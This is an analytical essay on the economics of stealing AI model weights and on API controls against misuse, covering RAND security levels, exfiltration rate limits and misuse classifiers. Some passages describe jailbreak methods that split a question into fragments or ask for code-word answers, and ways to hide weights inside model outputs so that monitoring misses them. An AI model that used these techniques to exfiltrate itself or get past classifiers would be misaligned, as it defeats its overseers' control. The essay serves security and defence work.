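A company that copies a model through its API needs thousands of accounts and ends up with an imitation. Someone who steals the weights gets the original, and nobody can ban him from using it. He still has to make money from it, and some thieves are much better placed to do that than others.

### What the weights are worth to different thieves

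*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs. He still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. He also needs the model's architecture, meaning how its layers fit together, but he may be able to work that out from the weights.

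An ordinary criminal would still struggle to profit. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and one AI chip can hold 200 gigabytes. He would need at least ten chips to run the model, and renting them at $4 an hour each would cost about $350,000 a year. A stolen API key would give him the same model without the hardware. If he mainly wants a model that never refuses, he can download an open-weight one and alter it. The non-profit Palisade Research removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars, according to its director's February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*.

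A thief could sell access to the stolen model, but he would be competing with resellers who use stolen API keys and pay nothing for chips. His product would also lose value quickly, because within months his customers could probably download an equally good open-weight model for free.

A competing developer already has the chips and engineers to run a stolen model privately. It could train its own models on the stolen model's answers and full reasoning, without usage limits. Its main difficulty would be keeping the theft secret, because many employees would have to know or be deceived, and any of them could expose the company to a ruinous lawsuit. Distilling the model through its API carries less risk and may cost only a few million dollars, so a competitor would probably try that first.

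An insider has the easiest access to the weights, but he usually has no chips or customers of his own, so he has to find a buyer or take the files to a new employer. He is also easier to catch than a foreign hacker, since the company knows his name and may have a record of what he opened.

A state doesn't need to profit from a stolen model. It can use the model for hacking or military research, run it on its own computers and keep the theft secret for years. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, plan for an attacker with about 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. The maximum budget is five times the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra, and far more than a commercial thief could justify. They are most concerned about developers whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves, because a state that stole such a model could use it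 to build better ones.

### Making money without running the model

A thief who threatens to publish the weights doesn't need chips to run the model, and the developer can pay him in cryptocurrency. Suppose the developer expects publication to cost it $100 million, and believes that paying would cut the chance of publication from 90% to 50%. Paying is then worth up to $40 million. But the thief can't prove that he has deleted every copy, and a developer that expects him to publish or sell the weights anyway has no reason to pay. The threat also weakens once the developer has a better model ready for release.

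A thief could earn more by selling the weights to a state than by exploiting them commercially. He would have to find an official willing to buy them, without approaching an undercover police officer. He could show that the files are genuine by letting the buyer question the model, but he would then have to hand over the weights and trust the buyer to pay. Only a few states could make good use of the weights, and those states have their own hackers, so he may not get a high price.

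Criminals have at least shown an interest in gaining access to unreleased models. A Russian-speaking gang that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days wanted to reach an unreleased Claude model, though it may have wanted only to use the model, not to copy its weights.

### What thieves have actually taken

RAND counts one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites press reports on the leaked weights of two language models, one from Meta in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in 2024. Neither leak shows that a thief can profit, since nobody needs to buy a model that is free online.

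The best-known prosecution concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another, and he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The department lists documents about Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, but no model weights.

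In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out part of the verdict (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, but the judge found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret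 theft*).

A sentence of that length may not deter an insider who expects to make millions. But Ding also has a criminal record and his business network is under sanctions, so his case hardly makes the crime look attractive.

In the most prominent case of 2026, a small group from a private online forum used Anthropic's Mythos model without authorization. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported in April that the group had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was located from information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

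The word "leaked" in that headline is misleading, because the reports describe people using the model and don't mention anyone copying its weights. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems, according to The Next Web. The company could therefore end the group's access, which it could not have done if the group had taken the weights.

Two other break-ins came close to AI companies' most valuable secrets, though the accounts of them don't mention stolen weights. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In 2022 a gang called Lapsus$ stole source code and 71,000 employees' login details from Nvidia, which makes most AI chips. The Palisade talk describes the gang as not far from a group of teenagers, and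 says they got in by tricking people, without needing any previously unknown software flaws.

None of these cases is a theft of weights for money. That is fairly good evidence that extortion over weights is rare, since an extortionist who isn't paid has a strong reason to carry out his threat publicly. It is much weaker evidence that competitors or states aren't stealing weights quietly. Many national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they know of.

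### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses terms from RAND's 2024 report, which draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. RAND divides attackers into five categories by skill and resources, and defines a security level for each. A system at security level 3 (SL3), for example, should stop attackers in the third category and below.

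The RAND report lists 38 ways to steal the weights. Many are familiar, such as using a stolen password or exploiting a flaw the victim hasn't fixed. Others include bribing an employee, getting an accomplice hired, tampering with equipment before delivery and picking up the electromagnetic signals that computers give off. The report mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The experts rated how feasible each method was for each category of attacker and considered eight realistic only for states.

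Each level includes the measures from the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Two-step login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
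| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, confidential computing, a ban on unauthorised devices |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers, supervision of everyone with access |

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that an attacker who defeats one layer still faces the others. Strong security in one area doesn't make up for weak security in another. If a researcher leaves a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, a thief can steal that copy without facing any of the defences around the main one.

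SL3 is the most relevant level for thieves who want money. SL2 would stop many ordinary criminals, but it relies on insiders being honest. SL4 and SL5 are meant to defend against states, though they also help against a criminal who has bought tools or access from a state.

The levels summarise expert opinion, and nobody has tested whether an SL3 system stops the gangs it is meant to stop. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers.

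The ratings also date from 2024, and criminals have since gained access to AI models that can find new software flaws. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's study, warns that AI will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. A developer that built its defences against the gangs of 2024 may now need some SL4 measures to keep out the same gangs.

### Attempts to reach SL5

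RAND concluded that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states, and that developing the missing tools might take five years. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, is trying to speed this up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as a non-profit project that brings together AI companies, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and security officials. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

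Thiergart and colleagues published the task force's first draft standard in March 2026. It covers measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips. A developer would keep its most important weights in "weight enclaves". Each enclave would be inside a single building and run only software the developer has tested and signed. The enclaves would sit within a larger research network that has no connection to the outside world.

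That design suits a model that a developer uses for its own research, but not one it sells through an API, because customers couldn't reach it. The design could also make training one model across several data centres impractical, since any large transfer between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks.

A private company can interview an applicant's references, but it lacks a government's powers to investigate him, and the task force doesn't know whether private screening can ever be good enough. The cost of SL5 is also uncertain. The speaker in the Palisade talk guessed that it would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but said he did not have a well-calibrated estimate.

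### The main controls

Reducing the number of copies is the simplest control. Suppose each copy of the weights has a 1% chance of exposure in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is exposed is about 33% with 40 copies and about 5% with five. RAND also recommends reducing the number of people with access, but its experts disagreed about how far to go. Some said a developer can't secure its weights unless it cuts the number to the low tens, while others thought a limit that low would be unnecessary or unworkable.

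If sensitive actions require two people's approval, a dishonest employee needs an accomplice and a hacker needs to take over two accounts. This works only if the second person checks what they are approving. An engineer who gets twenty routine requests a day may approve one without reading it.

Most employees who work with a model don't need to see its weights, and a hardened interface lets them do their work without that access. For example, a researcher who wants to know how a model does on a new test sends the test to a server that holds the weights, and the server returns only the score. Neither she nor someone who steals her password can download the weights. People who maintain the server may still be able to, so the developer has to watch them more closely.

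Screening is meant to keep dishonest people out of those jobs, but it has to continue after hiring because people's circumstances change. Ding made his arrangements with the Chinese companies after joining Google, so even a perfect background check on his first day would have missed them. RAND's SL3 therefore includes a continuing insider-threat programme, and SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity.

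Confidential computing protects weights while a model is running. Ordinary encryption can protect them on a disk, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the computer can then copy them. With confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the processor. The processor receives the key only after passing a check that it is genuine and is running approved software.

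In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing but considered it not yet ready for everyday use. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. Some of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and commercial products generally don't claim to withstand physical tampering with the chip. An attacker might also combine permitted operations in a way that leaks data.

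### How long it takes to get the weights out

Weights are much larger than most data that thieves steal, so a developer can protect them by limiting how fast data leaves the building. Copying two terabytes of weights means transferring 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, this takes about 4.4 hours and could finish overnight before anyone noticed. At 1 megabit (a million bits) a second, it takes about 185 days. That gives the developer about six months to find the intruder, and the model may be out of date before the transfer finishes.

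The limit has to be in hardware, because an intruder who controls the computers could switch off a software limit. A hardware limit works however the intruder got in. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network. The limit does not protect against an employee who walks out with a disk, or against the theft of small files. If Ding's 2,000 pages came to 6 megabytes of text, they would pass through a limit of 1 megabit per second in 48 seconds.

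A thief can shorten the 185 days by compressing the weights first. Developers compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work immediately, while a thief can accept more damage and repair it later with extra training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested this on a small open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights. They reduced each weight from 16 bits to an average of 1.15, then retrained the model on about 0.01% as much text as its developer had used. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

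If that worked on the 2-terabyte model, sending the compressed weights at 1 megabit a second would take about 13 days. But it may not work as well. When Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 7 billion weights about tenfold, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, though they gave it much less retraining. They also found signs that larger models are easier to compress, but they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and didn't test how well the largest model worked afterward.

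A thief can also send data through several channels at once. If he controls 100 servers, each with its own 1-megabit limit, each can send a different hundredth of the weights, and he finishes in less than two days even without compression. The developer therefore has to limit the total data leaving all the machines that hold the model.

A low limit on outbound data is difficult for a popular service, because customers' answers leave through the same connection. At four bytes per token, 1 megabit a second carries about 31,000 tokens, enough for about 600 people at a time if each receives 50 tokens a second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, some calling them extremely useful and others ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both may be right about different systems, since a research cluster that sends out only test scores can manage with a very low limit but a chatbot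 with a billion users can't.

If the developer inspects its traffic, the thief has to hide the weights inside ordinary answers, for example through small choices of wording. Brown and colleagues assume that he controls the server and has opened fake customer accounts to receive the data. They estimate the number of days as

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. They consider a model of 3.6 terabytes, 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of one tenth. Their assumptions give these times:

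| What each account receives per day | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | About 16 years | 188 days |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same text and image, and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

Images and speech matter because they take up far more data than text. A developer could reduce the danger by generating them on separate servers that never hold the main model's weights. The calculation also favors the thief by assuming about eight times as many accounts as Anthropic found in the three distillation campaigns combined. With 24,000 accounts, the 188 days would become more than four years.

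The longer the transfer takes, the more likely it is that someone notices. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, which gives the thief an 83% chance of finishing a 188-day transfer. If the daily chance of detection were 2%, the thief's chance of finishing would be about 2%. Good monitoring therefore makes a limit on outgoing data much more valuable.

Developers can also make it harder to hide data in answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes one method. A model's random choices of words come from a starting number, called a seed, so a separate, trusted server can run the model again with the same seed and check that it gives the same answer. The match is never perfect because computers round numbers slightly differently, and a thief can still hide a little data in those differences.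 In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, this left the thief less than 0.5% of the traffic for hidden data. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The check requires extra computing, though a model can process a finished answer several times faster than it can generate one. The check fails if the intruder also takes over the checking server, so that server needs separate hardware and software.

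Another option is to compress the answers, which lets the developer lower the limit on outgoing traffic without slowing down customers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that ordinary text generally compresses much better than weights do. It proposes an extreme version in which a weaker model writes the full reply and the strongest model sends only a few bits to answer its questions. A thief who broke into the strong model's servers would have almost no outgoing traffic in which to hide the weights.

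Changing the weights themselves seems less promising. Brown and colleagues trained a model to be harder to compress, but gained only 3% to 10%. They had more success with a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when the copy was made. It survived a short period of further training, but they did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. A watermark would make it riskier for a competitor to use stolen weights, but the developer can read it only after obtaining the stolen files, for example after a leak or through a court.

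### What developers promise and what outsiders know

Anthropic and OpenAI have published policies that tie their security to how dangerous their models are. OpenAI's policy defines a "High" security standard and leaves a stricter "Critical" standard for later, according to AI Lab Watch, which reviews AI companies' safety commitments. Anthropic has shown an interest in limiting outgoing data, and one of its employees co-authored Rinberg and colleagues' study. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind contributed to the draft SL5 standard, but this doesn't commit the companies to following it.

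AI Lab Watch argues that no company plans to reach SL5 on its own, because the cost and slower research would put it behind its competitors. The speaker in the Palisade talk, who used to work on security at Anthropic, expected commercial incentives to take companies to SL3 and perhaps SL4. A company worried only about its own losses to criminals could reasonably stop there, but states would remain a danger to everyone else.

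Outsiders can only estimate which level the companies have reached. In February 2024, the Palisade talk put most of them between SL2 and SL3. *Security*, a later talk by the head of the SL5 Task Force, described most as finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and a few as perhaps starting on SL4. In 2026, Attack Surface AI put the leading companies at roughly SL3. These estimates suggest some progress, but they are three people's judgements, and none reports an inspection. They also describe the companies as a group, so a customer can't use them to judge whether Anthropic's weights are safer than Google's.

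The Mythos case is a reason to be cautious about the higher estimates. Someone used a contractor's access and a good guess to reach a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. The weights may have had far better protection than the contractor's systems, but outsiders can't check.

RAND recommends that developers hire skilled outside teams to try to steal the weights. A developer could publish how far such a team got and how long its own staff took to notice, without describing the defences in detail. These results would be much better evidence of security than a list of installed controls.

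## Which API controls raise an attacker's costs, and what do they cost other users?

Someone who steals a model's weights can bypass all of the developer's API controls. Most other attackers have to send requests through an account, which gives the developer several chances to stop them or make the attack more expensive. Each control also affects honest customers, who greatly outnumber the attackers.

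### Opening an account

Identity and payment checks raise the price of a false account. Suppose a provider gives every new customer $5 of free credit, and a reseller can set up a false account for $1, making up to $4 on each. If requiring a phone number and payment card the provider hasn't seen before raises the reseller's cost to $6, he loses money on every account. The checks take a minute or two for an honest customer who has a phone and a card.

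Stricter checks involve identity documents. According to *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page on Anthropic's scheme for security professionals, individuals should have a passport, driving licence or identity card ready and may have to take a live selfie. A criminal could pay someone with genuine papers to apply for him, much as thieves pay money mules, but that costs more than inventing an email address, and the person could report him.

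Attackers can usually use an account whose owner has already passed the checks more cheaply than they can get a new account approved. Stricter checks on new accounts therefore make stolen keys more valuable, and they don't protect the customers whose keys are stolen.

Providers know little about their customers. In June 2026, for example, US export controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Most customers waited almost three weeks to get Fable 5 back.

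### Keys and limits

A short-lived credential gives a thief less time to use it. The non-profit that lost about $600,000 through one stolen key was losing nearly $29,000 a day. At that rate, a key that expired after seven days would have limited the loss to about $200,000, and one that expired after an hour to about $1,200. Expiry also makes old keys in published code useless.

A thief can get around expiring credentials by stealing whatever renews them. If he controls a programmer's computer, it may keep supplying him with new ones until somebody notices. The Cyber Verification Program already requires members to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 even its lowest tier will stop accepting long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends having programs prove their identity to receive a temporary credential. Setting this up is fairly easy for a company with its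 own cloud engineers but a lot of work for someone running a small program on a laptop.

Unit 42 also recommends network boundaries, which make a key work only from the company's own systems. A thief who finds such a key in public code has to break into the company's network before using it. Staff who work elsewhere have to connect through that network.

Spending limits reduce what each stolen key is worth. With a limit of $200 a day, a key gives a reseller at most $6,000 of use in a 30-day month, so he would need about 167 keys to get $1 million of use in that time. He can spread his customers' requests over more keys, as transfer stations already do, or take over an account that can raise the limit. Unit 42 therefore advises companies to review which accounts can do that.

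A spending limit can cut off an online shop's assistant on its busiest day of the year. An alert avoids this, but it only helps if someone reads it in time. A company that normally spends $50 a day could set its limit at $500, which leaves room for a busy day and still prevents a million-dollar bill.

Limits on the number of requests do less against fraud. Together, the AI personas on the dating apps sent about two messages a second, and a large company's customer-service assistant could easily send more.

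### How well misuse classifiers work

A classifier forces an attacker to spend time finding a request that gets past it. Most of the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, and the largest tests cover weapons, not crimes committed for money.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the model's answer as it appeared. The developers wrote rules on what to allow and forbid, and used them to generate training examples. In a test by Anthropic, 183 people then spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work across ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, had produced one universal jailbreak. The classifiers added 23.7% to computing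 costs and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could hide a question in harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or have the model answer in code words that made sense only alongside the question. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together. To reduce computation, they added a first-stage probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model has already produced while writing. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier for a closer look.

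People tested each version by trying to get detailed answers to eight weapons questions. A method counted as a high-risk flaw if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Version | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers for input and output | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
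| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. If the older design added about 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the final version adds less than 1%. The gain in security is less certain. Testers found one flaw in 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the older design's rate and about two at the rate of the version without a probe, so the improvement could be partly luck. The final version also refused slightly more traffic than the two versions before it.

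Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and none of them got all eight answers with one method. The one high-risk flaw took 30 hours to find, but a criminal would also have to pay for the searches that fail. At $100 an hour, all the testing would have cost about $174,000, which is a very rough price for a high-risk flaw because it rests on only one. However, experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the version without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

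Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of difficult science questions, but 49% and 32.3% with two kinds of disguise. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the gap between the two lower scores because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that lower accuracy less.

There is less evidence on hacking. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Days later, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless requests during ordinary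 coding.

Anthropic says these cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and scams unless the scheme involves malware or another form of hacking. Separate classifiers may catch some fraud and scams. The results on weapons and hacking therefore don't show that a provider could stop a dating-app studio or someone writing fake letters from a bank.

### Why most alarms can be false

The rarer malicious requests are, the larger the share of a classifier's alarms that are false. Consider an invented provider that receives 10 billion requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is malicious. That makes 100,000 malicious requests. A classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce these results:

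| | Malicious requests flagged | Innocent requests flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 95,000 | About 10 million | Under 1% |
| After a second stage | 90,250 | About 100,000 | About 47% |

The second stage examines only the requests that the first stage flagged. It catches 95% of the malicious requests among them and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. Adding this stage removes nearly 10 million false alarms, while only 4,750 more malicious requests are missed.

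The calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors, which is unlikely. Both classifiers might wrongly flag a teacher's question about how ransomware spreads for the same reason, especially if they were trained on the same examples. If the second stage wrongly flagged 10% of the innocent requests it saw, there would be about a million false alarms and only 8% of all alarms would be correct. Attackers can also cause shared errors by finding a disguise that gets past both stages.

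Using two different kinds of classifier should help. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between the scores of the probe and a separate classifier than between the scores of two separate classifiers. They measured this on jailbreak attempts, so the result is weak evidence about whether the probe and a separate classifier make the same mistakes with honest users.

Some honest users get far more false alarms than others. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, and The Hacker News (2026) notes that this figure includes correct blocks, so false alarms affected an even smaller share. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company had blocked almost all biology queries, so a biology student could hardly use the model for her subject. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules and reduced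 biology-related blocks by about 85%.

A blocked request usually goes to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns users to expect this often in cybersecurity work. Anthropic's charge for blocked requests doesn't apply to cybersecurity, so someone looking for a way past the cyber classifiers pays nothing for requests blocked before the model starts to answer.

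### Wider access for verified users

Cyber classifiers are most likely to wrongly flag people who defend computer systems. A defender may need to write a working attack to test a repair, and that request looks the same as a criminal's. AI companies have started to verify these users and relax the safeguards for them.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI let many more defenders apply for its cyber tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares its three levels of access in May. The ordinary model refused to write an attack on a published flaw. The version for verified defenders wrote the attack but refused to try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, prepared to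 try it.

OpenAI has kept its strongest cyber tools restricted since then. Fried (2026) reported in September that only a limited group of testers would get the full power of GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). In November the company introduced a model trained to find and confirm software flaws while staying within limits set by the researcher (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). The company is offering it first to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

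Anthropic's scheme had three tiers by October:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test security | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, with up to 25 users | None, because each review involves the US government |

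A criminal who wants this access has to pose as a defender or steal a real defender's login. Stealing a login is probably cheaper, so both companies require or are introducing login methods that a fake login page can't capture. An approved account is also a more valuable target than an ordinary one.

Verification establishes who a person is, but identity only partly predicts what he will do. One suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters gang claimed to have earned rewards for reporting flaws to companies he was also extorting. People who report flaws for rewards are among those who can apply for Defense Access, so he might have qualified if Anthropic didn't know about his other activities.

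These schemes also give AI companies power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that these companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. A security firm that waits months for approval may lose clients to one that was approved sooner.

### Comparing accounts and closing them

Providers can compare accounts to catch hackers as well as people copying their models. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that extend over many requests. These checks force an attacker to use more accounts and make them look unrelated. The attacker can also keep any single company from seeing the whole campaign by dividing the work between providers, or by sending only the hardest parts to a closed model and doing the rest on an open-weight one.

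Basing bans on several alarms also makes them fairer. If the invented provider has 100 million customers, each sends 100 requests a day. After both stages, an innocent request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off an alarm. Banning everyone after one alarm would ban about 700,000 honest customers in a week. Requiring three alarms in a week would reduce that to about six, as long as the errors were independent. A criminal who sent 100 malicious requests would set off about 90 alarms.

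An attacker could respond to bans by sending only two malicious requests a week from each account, but he would then need 50 accounts to send 100 requests a week. At $5 each, the accounts would cost $250, or $2.50 per request. If identity checks raised the price of an account to $40, each request would cost $20. Bans therefore work much better when accounts are expensive to replace.

The figure of six honest customers is too optimistic because the teacher who asks about ransomware will ask again next week, and each similar question is likely to set off the same false alarm. A provider needs people to review her case and a quick way for her to appeal. The same is true when a key is stolen, since closing the account stops the thief but also cuts off the owner's business.

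### Sharing warnings between companies

A jailbreak or a set of false accounts is more valuable if the attacker can reuse it at several companies. Companies can limit reuse by sharing warnings, because the attacker may then have to develop a new method after the first company catches him. He can respond by moving to a provider that doesn't share warnings, or to an open-weight model.

Some companies already share information about attacks. Unit 42 shares its findings on stolen keys, including internet addresses that attackers used, with other security companies in the Cyber Threat Alliance. After the problems with Fable 5, Anthropic promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

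The draft scale rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 based on how far it takes an attacker beyond his existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that made a model find the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

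Sharing information about attackers' methods and IP addresses does little harm to honest users, though an innocent person may later get an address that an attacker used. Sharing lists of banned customers would be riskier. A developer wrongly banned by one company can currently switch to a competitor, but a shared list could shut her out of every company that uses it.

### Who gives up privacy or access

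To compare accounts, a provider has to keep records of what people ask. Anthropic logs every time its staff look at the retained data, says it won't train new models on it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases, but customers still have to trust the company with their data. Rescorla notes that a provider can misuse its records, lose them to a hacker or have to hand them over in a lawsuit, as when a court ordered OpenAI to disclose more than 20 million chat logs to the *New York Times*. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some independent evaluators withheld their private test questions from Fable 5 because of the retention rule, which left the public with less information about the model.

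Larger customers may get better terms. Members of the Cyber Verification Program normally have to accept data retention, but Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

Identity checks make these records more sensitive by attaching a name to them. A journalist with leaked documents or a woman planning to leave a violent husband has good reason to stay anonymous. Other people, including many refugees, can't comply because they have no valid documents. Providers can limit the harm by asking for documents only when someone wants the riskiest abilities. A security researcher who has lost their passport then can't use Defense Access but, like anyone else, can still ask about a medical problem.

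Small developers find verification harder than large ones. A small firm that tests clients' security can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access by showing a recent credit for reporting a flaw or membership of a recognised industry body. Without either, it needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A person working alone can apply only for the lowest tier. The firm also needs separate approval to use its access for clients. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own requests to the model.

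These requirements are reasonable ways to tell a real firm from a fake one, but an honest new firm has to wait until it is a year old to meet them. A criminal can avoid that delay by using an open-weight model.

### Is it enough to raise an attacker's costs?

Rescorla argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical. An attacker who can't get past the filters on a closed model can switch to an open-weight one. Removing the refusals trained into its weights only slightly reduces its ability, and altered versions are already widely available, so restricting new models would not help much. Rescorla concludes that policy should focus on reducing the harm from misuse, for example by making software more secure and improving authentication for phone and video calls.

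The best reply is that a provider only has to make a financially motivated attack cost more than it earns, rather than prevent every attack. Anthropic has a similar stated aim for Fable 5. It considers perfect protection against jailbreaks probably impossible, so it wants the remaining ones to be slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. Rescorla's argument allows for this, because he accepts that attackers who switch to open-weight models have to supply their own computing power and get slightly worse results.

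Whether raising an attacker's costs prevents a crime depends on how much the crime earns. One search for flaws in smart contracts made only about 8 cents per attempt, so an extra cost of 10 cents per attempt would have made it unprofitable. A gang that expects a ransom of $2 million could afford $174,000 for a jailbreak. One skilled person could also find a jailbreak and sell it to hundreds of less skilled criminals, which would reduce the cost to each. Wider use would make the jailbreak easier for the provider to notice and block, so the seller would probably have to keep finding new ones.

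API controls can cost an attacker no more than he would lose by switching from the closed model to his next-best option. The dating-app studio would have lost very little, because it could easily have switched to an open-weight model. A gang attacking well-defended software could lose a lot, at least until open-weight models catch up.

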